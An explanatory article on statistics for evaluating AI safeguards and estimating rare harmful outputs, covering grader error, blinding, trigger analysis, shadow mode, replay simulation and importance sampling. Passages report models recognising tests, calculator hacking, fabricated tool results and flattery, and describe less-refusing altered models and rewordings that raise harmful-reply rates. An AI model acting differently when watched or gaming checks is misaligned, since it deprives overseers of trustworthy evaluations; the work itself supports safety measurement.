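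Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. For a rare harm, their condition requires a false positive rate below roughly the base rate. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction works much better for common outcomes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the usual confidence intervals for uncorrected scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, corrected intervals for six models' win rates were also reliable, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

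Correcting the harm rate for grader error does not restore the power lost to false flags. If the grader has the same error rates in both arms, the correction divides both the difference in flag rates and its standard error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Their ratio does not change, so the trial still needs 29 million interactions per arm.

### Combining model and human labels

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts with the grader's flag rate on all traffic and uses a random sample of human labels to estimate how far off it is. A later version, PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the grader:

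p = h + λ × (F − f)

People label a share h of the sample as harmful. The grader flags a share f of the same sample and a share F of all traffic. If f is higher than F, the sample happens to contain a higher share of flagged replies than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses human labels alone.

With λ = 1, the original method would make the estimate in the example worse, because false flags raise its variance to 20 times that of an estimate from the human labels alone. The best λ is 0.045, which reduces the number of human labels needed by only 4%. If the harm occurred in 10% of replies and the grader had 95% sensitivity and specificity, PPI++ would reduce that number by 60%.

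The gain is small for rare harms because nearly all of a random sample is harmless and unflagged. Reviewers can instead concentrate on flagged items, as long as the calculation weights each label to reflect its chance of selection. If they read every flagged item and a random sample of the unflagged ones, prediction-powered inference gives the same estimate as the two-stage formula F × a + (1 − F) × b.

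Ignoring those weights can produce absurd results. If the team labels a set in which half the replies are harmful and treats it as a random sample, the estimated harm rate with λ = 1 is about 2,550 per 100,000. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the share of harmful replies differs between the labelled set and the traffic. But the correction requires the grader's error rates to be the same in both. If the harmless replies in the labelled set are mostly near misses, and specificity on them is 99%, the corrected rate is about −950 per 100,000.

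### When the grader's errors differ between the arms

If a grader makes the same errors in both arms, a useless safeguard produces no difference on average. Errors that differ between the arms can make a useless safeguard appear to work or hide the benefit of an effective one. For instance, a crisis prompt may add sympathetic language and a helpline number to a reply that still contains dangerous instructions, and a grader that associates helplines with safety may pass it.

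Suppose a safeguard doesn't reduce the harm but makes harmless replies sound gentler, and the grader's false positive rate falls from 0.100% to 0.095%. Flags fall by 5 per 100,000 interactions, about twice the drop that halving the harm would cause. If the team applies the Rogan-Gladen formula with the control arm's error rates, the safeguard appears to have eliminated all the harm. If the false positive rate instead rose to 0.105%, a safeguard that halved the harm would appear to increase it. In a trial with 29 million interactions per arm, the false improvement in the first case would be nearly six standard errors from zero, and more traffic would make either error look more certain.

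A grader's error rates can differ by far more than that depending on which model's answers it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured grader quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, its scores were closer, at 0.64 and 0.67.

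Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can then be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by five percentage points. When the grader's J differed by 0.3 between the models, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was more biased than the raw scores. On one real set of questions, the correction gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals.

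J alone is a poor way to judge a grader when harms are rare. The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.95, although over 95% of its flags are false. The stricter threshold lowers its J to 0.60, but a trial that counts unreviewed flags then needs less than a third as much traffic.

Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release. When the graders had changed since an earlier release, the researchers recalculated that release's test results. This prevents a change of grader from looking like a change in the model, but error rates may still differ because the same grader can make different errors when the replies change.

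Reading the flagged replies in both arms removes most of the difference in false positives, but not any difference in sensitivity. If the grader catches 95% of harmful replies in the control arm but only 70% in the treated arm, where they are more gently worded, a safeguard that prevents no harm appears to remove 26% of it. To detect this, the team needs to look in each arm for harmful replies that the grader missed.

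### Blinding and how to check it

Reviewers who know which replies came from the safeguarded system may judge them more kindly. Blinding, which the Salk trial used, means hiding from reviewers which arm of the test each reply came from. To do this, the team removes model names and dates, mixes replies from both arms in one queue and has the same reviewers label them over the same period. A model grader also needs blinding, since a label such as "new safety version" in its input could affect its verdict.

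A crisis prompt is harder to hide because its text is part of the conversation. Reviewers can first judge the reply with the prompt masked, then judge the complete reply. The first judgement shows whether the rest of the reply contained harmful instructions, and the second includes any mitigating effect of the prompt. The team should decide before the trial which judgement counts as the outcome.

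Reviewers can test the blinding by guessing the arm after they label each reply. Over 400 guesses, reviewers who cannot tell the arms apart would usually be right 45% to 55% of the time. A higher rate shows that something in the replies reveals the arm, though it does not prove that this changed the labels.

The team can test whether wording alone changes the grader's verdict by adding the safeguard's usual phrases to replies known to be harmful and having the grader label both versions. If the grader flags 475 of 500 originals but only 430 of the edited copies, the phrases have lowered its sensitivity from 95% to 86%. The added phrases must not make the replies less harmful, because the grader could then be right to flag fewer of them.

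OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from its updated GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The automated results also showed a reduction. But OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. If they knew and expected an improvement, their expectations could have contributed to the difference they found.

### When the search may not be sensitive enough

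Low sensitivity matters most when a developer concludes that a danger is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. A model with such misalignment would pursue harmful aims across many settings. The argument rests partly on tests that looked for this behaviour and on experience with earlier models.

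In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

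They doubt the assessment's sensitivity. If an assessment never raised a false alarm and detected 95% of cases of severe misalignment, a clean result would lower the odds of severe misalignment by a factor of 20. If it detected only half of cases, a clean result would halve the odds. Reading the same transcripts more carefully would not help if the model behaves well because it recognises the test.

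Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report. In March, METR (2026) had also questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment when it reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Tests are often easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use. A clean result on such tests may therefore not carry over to real use, although this finding does not establish that the models behaved better because the tests were recognisable.

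Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not measure how often the report's methods miss misalignment. Measuring that would require positive controls, such as models trained to misbehave covertly. Even those would show only how well the methods detect the kinds of misbehaviour researchers had thought to build in.

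## Getting more evidence from the same traffic

Most interactions in a trial carry no information about the safeguard because it would never have acted on them. Labelling them still costs money, and the harms among them add random variation to both arms. A team can learn more from the same traffic by concentrating on cases where the safeguard would act. The options, from most to least expensive, are running a live trial, running the safeguard in the background, and replaying recorded conversations through it.

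### Counting only the cases where the safeguard would act

Suppose a safeguard sends risky messages to a safer model. It picks out 60% of the messages that would otherwise get a harmful reply, and the safer model prevents the harm in 90% of those cases, so harmful replies fall by 54% overall. If p is the base rate, a trial that counts every harmful reply needs about 39/p interactions per arm. Trigger analysis counts harmful replies only where the safeguard acted or would have acted. This lowers the base rate to 0.6p but raises the relative reduction to 90%, so the trial needs total traffic of only about 18/p interactions per arm.

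Trigger analysis helps because it drops events that the safeguard could not affect. With traffic of 18/p per arm, it would count an expected 10.7 harmful replies in the control arm and 1.1 in the treated arm. Counting all traffic would add about seven to each arm. Those extra events would not change the expected difference between the arms, but their random variation would make it harder to detect.

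Trigger analysis reduces labelling much more than it reduces traffic. At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, the trial that counts everything must label about 786,000 interactions per arm, while trigger analysis needs traffic of about 356,000 per arm. If the safeguard acts on 0.5% of interactions, only about 1,800 of those need labels, few enough for people to read. A model grader also does better on triggered interactions because harm is more common among them, at 0.6% in the control arm. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be right about 85% of the replies it flagged, compared with 4.5% in ordinary traffic. But triggered interactions include many near misses, and if these lower specificity to 99%, the 85% drops to 36%.

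The saving in traffic depends mainly on how much harm the safeguard misses. The table assumes that the safeguard prevents 90% of the harm in the cases it acts on.

| Share of harmful cases that trigger the safeguard | Interactions per arm, all traffic | Interactions per arm, trigger analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 441/p | 53/p |
| 60% | 39/p | 18/p |
| 95% | 12/p | 11/p |

*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) estimates a much larger gain. Its rule of thumb is that trigger analysis reduces variance about 20-fold if 5% of users trigger a feature. The rule suits an outcome such as spending, which may vary as much among untriggered users as among triggered ones. With a rare harm, most of the variation comes from the few interactions that contain events. In the example, the untriggered 99.5% of traffic contains only 40% of the control arm's events, so the gain from discarding it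 is a factor of about two.

Trigger analysis measures the 90% reduction among triggered interactions, not the 54% reduction across all traffic. To find the absolute effect on all traffic, the team multiplies the difference among triggered interactions by the share of interactions that trigger. Here, 0.54 percentage points times 0.5% gives 2.7 harmful replies prevented per 100,000 interactions. The overall relative reduction also depends on the share of harmful replies that occur in triggered interactions, here 60%, which has to come from another source, such as shadow mode.

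### Running the trigger in both arms

To learn which interactions in the control arm would have triggered the safeguard, the team runs the trigger in both arms, but in the control arm it only logs the result. Hospitals have used the same design. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, doctors treating patients with acute kidney injury saw a pop-up prompting them to reconsider certain medicines. For control patients, the software logged the alert without showing it to doctors.

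Running two systems on every interaction can take a lot of compute. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) describes a way to check only a random sample. At Amazon, this lowered the standard error by 36%, equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much traffic. The method estimates how often each product triggers a difference between two versions of a ranking system. It would work less well for a safeguard that acts on 0.5% of messages, since a small sample of one user's messages would usually contain no trigger. However, many safeguards use a classifier that needs little enough compute to run on every message.

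The comparison is fair only if the safeguard does not change who triggers it. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) tests this by comparing the number of triggered units in each arm. The safeguard cannot affect a user's first trigger, because it has not yet acted on that person, but it can affect later ones, since someone who has seen a crisis prompt may write differently afterwards. The usual solution is to include each user from their first trigger and count everything that happens next. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends this over counting only triggered sessions, because it does not assume that the effect is confined to those sessions.

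*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a large trial of this kind, which Twitter ran in early 2021. The trial tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a reply that an algorithm had classified as offensive. Twitter randomised users when they first wrote such a reply, so people who never wrote one did not enter the trial. Over six weeks it enrolled 219,052 users, 109,551 in the control arm and 109,501 in the treated arm. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 470 between the arms, so a gap of 50 gives no sign of a faulty trigger.

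Users who saw the prompt revised 22% of the flagged replies, cancelled 9% and sent the other 69% unchanged. The treatment group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies per user than the control group. It also wrote about 6% fewer replies that qualified for the prompt (212,848 against 226,095). An analysis of what happened to each flagged reply would not have shown this drop.

The trial has a weakness that also matters for AI safeguards. Twitter used the same algorithm to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies. Before the trial, human labellers had agreed with the algorithm on 95% of 1,929 flagged tweets, but the people who wrote those tweets had not seen a prompt. If some people in the trial learned to write insults that the algorithm missed, part of the measured improvement came from the algorithm detecting a smaller share of offensive replies.

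A feature that users must switch on themselves poses a different problem, because nobody in the control arm gets the chance to opt in. Deng and colleagues reweight the control arm to resemble the treated users who did not opt in. Any remaining difference between those groups should be noise, and subtracting part of it makes the main comparison more precise. In one real experiment, this reduced variance 60-fold. The reduction would be much smaller for rare harms, for the same reason that the 20-fold rule does not apply to them.

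### When every reply differs

Retraining a model changes the wording of nearly every reply, so there is no set of untriggered interactions to discard. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, replaces the yes-or-no trigger with a weight. Let a be the probability that the new model gives a particular reply and b the probability that the old model gives it. In a trial with equal arms, the weight of that outcome is

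w = (a − b) / (a/2 + b/2)

If both models are equally likely to give the reply, w is 0 and the outcome doesn't affect the estimate. If only one of them could have given it, w is 2 or −2. An ordinary comparison gives every outcome one of these two weights. A reply with probability 30% under the new model and 10% under the old one gets a weight of 1. Jeunen proves that this estimate is at least as precise as the ordinary comparison when one subtracts the best constant from the outcomes.

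*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method that also chooses which responses to show during the trial. In simulations, it needed 39% to 51% of the traffic of an ordinary trial to reach the same accuracy. Both methods work best when a system chooses among a few fixed responses, such as three versions of a crisis message. Two language models seldom assign similar probabilities to the exact wording of a long reply, so most weights would be close to 2 or −2 and the gain would be small.

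### Why past user data helps so little

Companies often make experiments more precise with data from before the trial. A common method, CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data), uses each user's past behaviour to predict the outcome and then analyses what the prediction leaves unexplained. According to Deng and colleagues, this reduces variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the adjustment and the original estimate.

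For a rare yes-or-no harm, that correlation is small even if past data are an excellent predictor of it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users experience the harm during a trial, and that the 1% of users whom past data rate as highest-risk account for half of the cases. Only 5% of this high-risk group experience the harm, and chance largely determines which ones. The correlation is 0.16, so the variance falls by 2.4%. The same data are more useful for deciding whom to study. A trial limited to the high-risk group would keep half of the events and reduce labelling a hundredfold, although its result would apply only to that group.

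### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a developer runs the safeguard on live traffic without letting it act, and records what it would have done. If a filter would have caught 27 of 30 harmful outputs, its catch rate is 90%, with an exact 95% interval from about 73% to 98%.

Thirty events are enough because the developer learns directly whether the filter would have caught each one. A trial has to infer the catch rate from the difference between two groups of users, and the count in each group varies by chance. To estimate a catch rate c with the same standard error, a trial with equal arms needs

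2 × (2 − c) / c

times as much traffic. That is 2.4 times as much for a filter that catches 90% of harmful outputs and 6 times as much for one that catches half. At a base rate of 5 per 100,000, shadow mode takes about 600,000 interactions to collect 30 events, while the trial would take about 1.5 million.

The team has to find harmful outputs independently of the filter. If it looked only among flagged outputs, the catch rate would always be 100%. A separate grader can search all the traffic, but it may miss the same cases as the filter. Suppose a filter catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs, and the grader finds 95% of those 60 but only half of the other 40. The team then counts 57 harmful outputs that the filter caught and 20 that it missed, and estimates a catch rate of 74% instead of 60%.

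A grader that works differently from the filter is less likely to miss what the filter misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's filters against help with weapons of mass destruction, offers some evidence. A classifier can be a separate language model that reads the conversation, or a probe that reads the internal activations of the model writing the reply. On a set of attacks by human testers, scores from a probe and a separate language model were less correlated than scores from two separate language models.

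Anthropic ran the final version of this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Harmless requests that the filter would block therefore make up at most 0.05% of that traffic, but calculating a catch rate would require a count of the harmful exchanges it let through. Anthropic tested for such misses separately by hiring attackers, who made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability.

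Shadow mode also doesn't measure how people respond to a safeguard. Someone whose request is blocked may rephrase it or go to another chatbot. If a third of blocked users rephrase and eventually get the harmful output, a filter with a catch rate of 90% prevents only 60% of the harm. Shadow mode can show whether a crisis prompt would have appeared at the right moments, but not whether it would have helped anyone.

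Medical researchers face the same limit when they test diagnostic software silently. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that such a test can assess the software's accuracy and reliability on incoming cases, but cannot directly show that it saves pathologists time or changes clinical decisions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found silent trials varied greatly in how they were run and which measures they used.

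### Replaying conversations with and without the safeguard

In a paired replay, the team takes a recorded conversation up to a user's message and generates two replies, one with the safeguard and one without. Only pairs with exactly one harmful reply give evidence about which system is better. If the safeguard does nothing, the harmful reply in such a pair is equally likely to come from either system, so the team can use the same coin-toss calculation as in the exact test for two arms. Applied to pairs, this calculation is called McNemar's test.

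Pairing helps when the same conversations tend to produce the harm again and again. Let q be the chance that a conversation which produced one harmful reply would produce another if the unprotected model tried again. For a safeguard that halves the chance of harm in every conversation, 80% power requires about

n ≈ 31.4 × (1.5 − q) / p

conversations, each replayed both ways.

| Chance of a repeat, q | Conversations needed | At 5 per 100,000 |
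|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47/p | 942,000 |
| 10% | 44/p | 879,000 |
| 50% | 31/p | 628,000 |
| 100% | 16/p | 314,000 |

If q is close to zero, the two replies are almost never both harmful, and pairing is no better than comparing two separate groups. If certain conversations always produce harm, pairing cuts the required sample size by two thirds. A team can estimate q with little effort by regenerating replies to conversations that have already produced a harmful reply. For a filter that reads finished replies, the team doesn't need a second reply because both sides of the comparison use the same text, which makes the replay equivalent to running shadow mode on old records.

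A replay can also generate several replies to each conversation. Ten replies to each of 100,000 conversations produce the same expected number of events as one reply to each of a million. If q is 10%, the design effect is about 1.9, so ten replies to the same conversation give as much information about the harm rate as a little over five independent replies.

To continue a replay beyond one reply, testers have to decide what the user says next. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses a fixed script in which the user asks for everyday help and mentions signs of distress in passing. Every model receives the same 25 messages, so differences between models cannot come from what the user says. However, the scripted user cannot react to the model, so the messages have to make sense whatever it replies. A researcher read 30 complete conversations and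 found only mild inconsistencies, such as the user asking for help planning a trip after the model had already declined to help with it.

Other researchers have a second model play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 16,271 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and another 16,284 with an added prompt that gave the chatbot the user's age and instructions for keeping teenagers safe. All of them started from the same 106 scenarios, with about 150 conversations per scenario in each condition. If chatbots respond alike to the same scenario, the test provides much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated conversations would.

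Testers can use simulated users to check whether a safer reply changes what follows. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) ran conversations up to the first reply that scored at least 7 on a scale of concern. It then continued each conversation twice, once unchanged and once with that reply rewritten to calm the situation. The chatbot's next reply was significantly less concerning after the rewrite. A replay that stops after one reply would miss this benefit. A paired test could detect the effect without the very large samples that rare harms require because it compared graded scores in conversations that had already gone wrong.

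### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and regenerate the replies with the model awaiting release. An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. Finally, the researchers freeze the graders' instructions and record the misbehaviour rates as predictions to check after release.

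The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the three earlier GPT-5 models. It left out business customers, coding tools, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The graders covered 20 categories, 11 of them disallowed or sensitive content and nine mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

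The researchers preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4. The first two were that the simulation would predict its rates better than assuming no change since GPT-5.2, and better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a stated rate. For the three earlier models, the researchers could only check the method in retrospect.

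The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases and the nine categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the difficult prompts seven. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

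The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and the methods differed in accuracy on five of them. The simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong in all five, which gives a two-sided p-value of 6% by McNemar's test. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. These errors show a real defect in the difficult prompts, but they share one cause and so are not three independent pieces of evidence.

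Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not predict better than the assumption of no change. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). That average is a poor measure of how well the simulation predicts rare harms, because the most common behaviours dominate it. The simulation's greatest success was predicting that false claims about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 207. Its error on fabricated facts, where it predicted 127 and the actual rate was 322, offset that success almost exactly. Unsafe assistance with self-harm affected the average less than one five-hundredth as much as either of these categories.

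The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where a category's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This would be more useful if developers knew before a release which rates would change that much. The simulation also predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

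The worst error was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference between the replay and live traffic must come from the simulated environment. Without this source of error, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Tools are hard to simulate because search results and files change, and an untested model could do damage with access to live systems. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, another model imitated the tools. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool results, the figure rose to 49.5%. Random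 guessing would give 50%.

A constant error in the simulated environment distorts a comparison less when both sides are simulated. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the harassment rate rose from 32 to 70 per 100,000 in live traffic and from 28 to 39 in simulation. The simulation underestimated both the new rate and the increase, but showed the correct direction. A developer testing a safeguard should therefore compare replays with and without the safeguard, rather than compare a replay with the safeguard to live traffic.

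Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the method. When 100,000 public conversations from WildChat replaced OpenAI's records, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay results were correct about which of two models had the lower rate 64% of the time.

### The rarest behaviour that an audit could find

To test the third hypothesis, that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour, Williams and colleagues needed a detection threshold. They assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 live conversations. Ten in 700,000 is 1.4 per 100,000, but a behaviour with that rate would appear fewer than ten times in 46% of such samples, so the threshold has to be a higher rate.

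The researchers accepted a 5% chance of missing anything above the threshold and assumed that there were at most ten new behaviours. Dividing the 5% among ten leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is then the rate at which a behaviour has only a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer. In a Poisson distribution, this requires an expected count λ of about 20:

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

The audit found no new behaviour, which supports the hypothesis. But if all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages resembled the sample, a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 70,000 times a day. With the 200,000 conversations available for each earlier model, the threshold would have been 10 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest detecting rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

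The threshold also assumes that ten examples are enough for the audit to detect a behaviour. If it took 30, the threshold would be 6.6 per 100,000. The only evidence on this point comes from a single case, in which the researchers applied the audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1 and it detected calculator hacking. This was the only new misaligned behaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common.

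## Using importance sampling to estimate rare harmful outputs

Sampling replies at their natural frequency, as OpenAI's replays do, becomes very expensive when a harm is rare. If each reply is harmful with probability μ and a tester draws n independent replies, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about

1 / √(nμ)

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful replies (nμ = 100). If 1 in 100,000 replies is harmful, that means sampling 10 million replies. If one in a billion is harmful, it means sampling about 100 billion, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

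Importance sampling draws replies from a distribution in which harm is more common, then weights each reply to estimate the rate of harm in the original distribution. Most recent work on language models holds the prompt fixed and estimates the chance that a reply to it is harmful. Replies to the same prompt vary because the model chooses each word partly at random.

### The estimator

Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives reply y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the total probability of all harmful replies:

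μ = Σ p(y) × h(y)

The tester draws n replies from an altered model, which gives reply y with probability q(y), and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

where the sum runs over the n replies. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the reply's weight. If the altered model gives a reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, that reply counts for one-thousandth.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it equals the true rate on average over many repetitions. To see why, take the expected value of a single term in the sum:

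Σ q(y) × h(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ p(y) × h(y) = μ

The q(y) cancels, so the estimate is correct on average whichever altered model the tester uses, unless that model can never give some harmful reply that the original can. In that case, the reply drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

The ideal sampling distribution is

q*(y) = p(y) × h(y) / μ

The ideal sampling distribution, q*, contains only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as in the original model. Every weight then equals μ, the original model's probability of giving a harmful reply, so a single reply would give the exact answer. But calculating q* requires μ, which is what testers are trying to estimate. In practice, they look for an altered model that gives harmful replies often and roughly preserves their relative frequencies.

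### An example with three replies

Suppose a model can give only three replies to a prompt: a refusal, a bluntly harmful reply and a subtly harmful one. Its harm rate is 10 per million. The table shows two altered versions of the model that could supply the samples.

| Reply | Original model, per million | Altered model A | Weight under A | Altered model B | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
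| Refusal | 999,990 | 50% | not needed | 50% | not needed |
| Blunt harm | 2 | 10% | 0.00002 | 49.9% | 0.000004 |
| Subtle harm | 8 | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.1% | 0.008 |

Ten replies from model A might contain five refusals, one blunt reply and four subtle ones. Each refusal counts as zero and each of the five harmful replies counts as 0.00002, so the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 / 10 = 0.00001, which is the true rate. The number of harmful replies varies by chance, but 100 replies from model A are enough for a relative error of 10%.

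Model B gives harmful replies just as often, but nearly all of them are blunt. In 90% of samples of 100 replies, there is no subtle reply. The tester then sees about 50 harmful replies with identical weights and estimates a rate of 2 per million, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent relative error of 10%. Most of the other samples contain one subtle reply, which adds 80 per million and makes the estimate about eight times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the method is still unbiased, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an underestimate that looks precise.

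Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that explain the difference between the models. Relative to μ², it is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the altered model's replies that are harmful, and D measures how much the mix of harmful replies has changed. To calculate D, one squares each harmful reply's share of the original model's harm, divides by its share of the altered model's harm, adds up the results and subtracts 1. Both altered models have r = 0.5, but D is 0 for model A and 319 for model B. Getting the true relative error down to 10% therefore takes about 64,000 replies from model B, which is still about 150 times fewer than plain sampling needs. A tester could wrongly conclude that 100 replies from model B are enough.

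Long replies make uneven weights more likely. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the reply's weight is about 17,000.

### Checking the weights

The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights w of the harmful replies:

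ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Fifty equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of 50. If one of 50 harmful replies from model B is subtle, the ESS falls to 1.05, because that reply determines nearly the whole estimate. But in the 90% of samples with no subtle reply, the weights are all equal and the ESS is about 50. Yang and colleagues note that the observed ESS in their own method can also stay high however much harm the sample has missed.

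Other checks have blind spots too.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The average weight of all replies, harmless ones included, should be about 1 | Errors in the calculated probabilities | Rare harms: losing the subtle replies changes the average by 0.000008 |
| Repeat the estimate with new samples | Occasional huge weights | Harm that most samples lack: five samples of 100 from model B all lack subtle replies 61% of the time |
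| Use a second altered model, built differently | Harm that only one of the models gives | Harm that neither gives |
| Compare with plain sampling | Any large underestimate | Errors at rates too low for plain sampling to measure |

Plain sampling can expose a badly wrong importance-sampling estimate with far fewer replies than it needs to reach 10% precision. If the estimate is 2 harmful replies per million but the true rate is 10 per million, 500,000 replies from the original model would contain five harmful ones on average, rather than one. The chance of seeing four or more would be 73%, compared with 2% if the estimate were right.

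The tester can also draw some of the replies from the original model, which guarantees that every harmful reply has some chance of appearing. If a tenth of the replies come from the original model, no weight can exceed 10, and the method needs at most ten times as many replies as plain sampling. In a sample of 100, though, replacing ten of model B's replies with the original model's would hardly help, because those ten would almost certainly all be refusals.

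A sample with no harmful replies is also harder to interpret under importance sampling than under plain sampling. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the altered model's rate of harmful replies, but not on the original model's, because the two may fail in different ways.

### Drawing samples from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to safety-trained models. They altered each model so that it refused less often, sampled replies from the altered version, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would reply harmfully. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also more uneven weights, so they tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one that came closest to the ideal sampling distribution.

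The researchers tested the method on the StrongREJECT requests, using 10,000 replies to each request from plain sampling as the reference. The weighted estimates matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. In those tests, the advantage over plain sampling was greatest when the bad replies were rarest.

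If a harm is much rarer than 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 replies will usually contain no examples of it, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found none. The agreement therefore supports the method only at rates of about 1 in 10,000 or higher. Some of the published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those against plain sampling.

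Angell and colleagues then used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28%.

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording a request, but plain sampling confirmed that the effect was large. The researchers drew 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% of the original requests harmfully at least once, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

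A precise estimate for one wording of a prompt can be far from the harm rate for its topic. Suppose a tester averages over 300 prompts on a topic, of which 299 have a 1 in 10 million probability of producing a harmful output and one has a 28% probability. The average is 0.09%, and almost all of it comes from that one prompt. Better estimates for the other 299 would make almost no difference, but testing another 300 prompts might change the average completely.

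### Testing the method on much rarer events

To test whether importance sampling works at rates near one in a billion, researchers need events with known probabilities. Yang and colleagues used a harmless event, the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a reply. Because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, researchers can establish the true rate precisely from ordinary replies, even if the token never appears in them.

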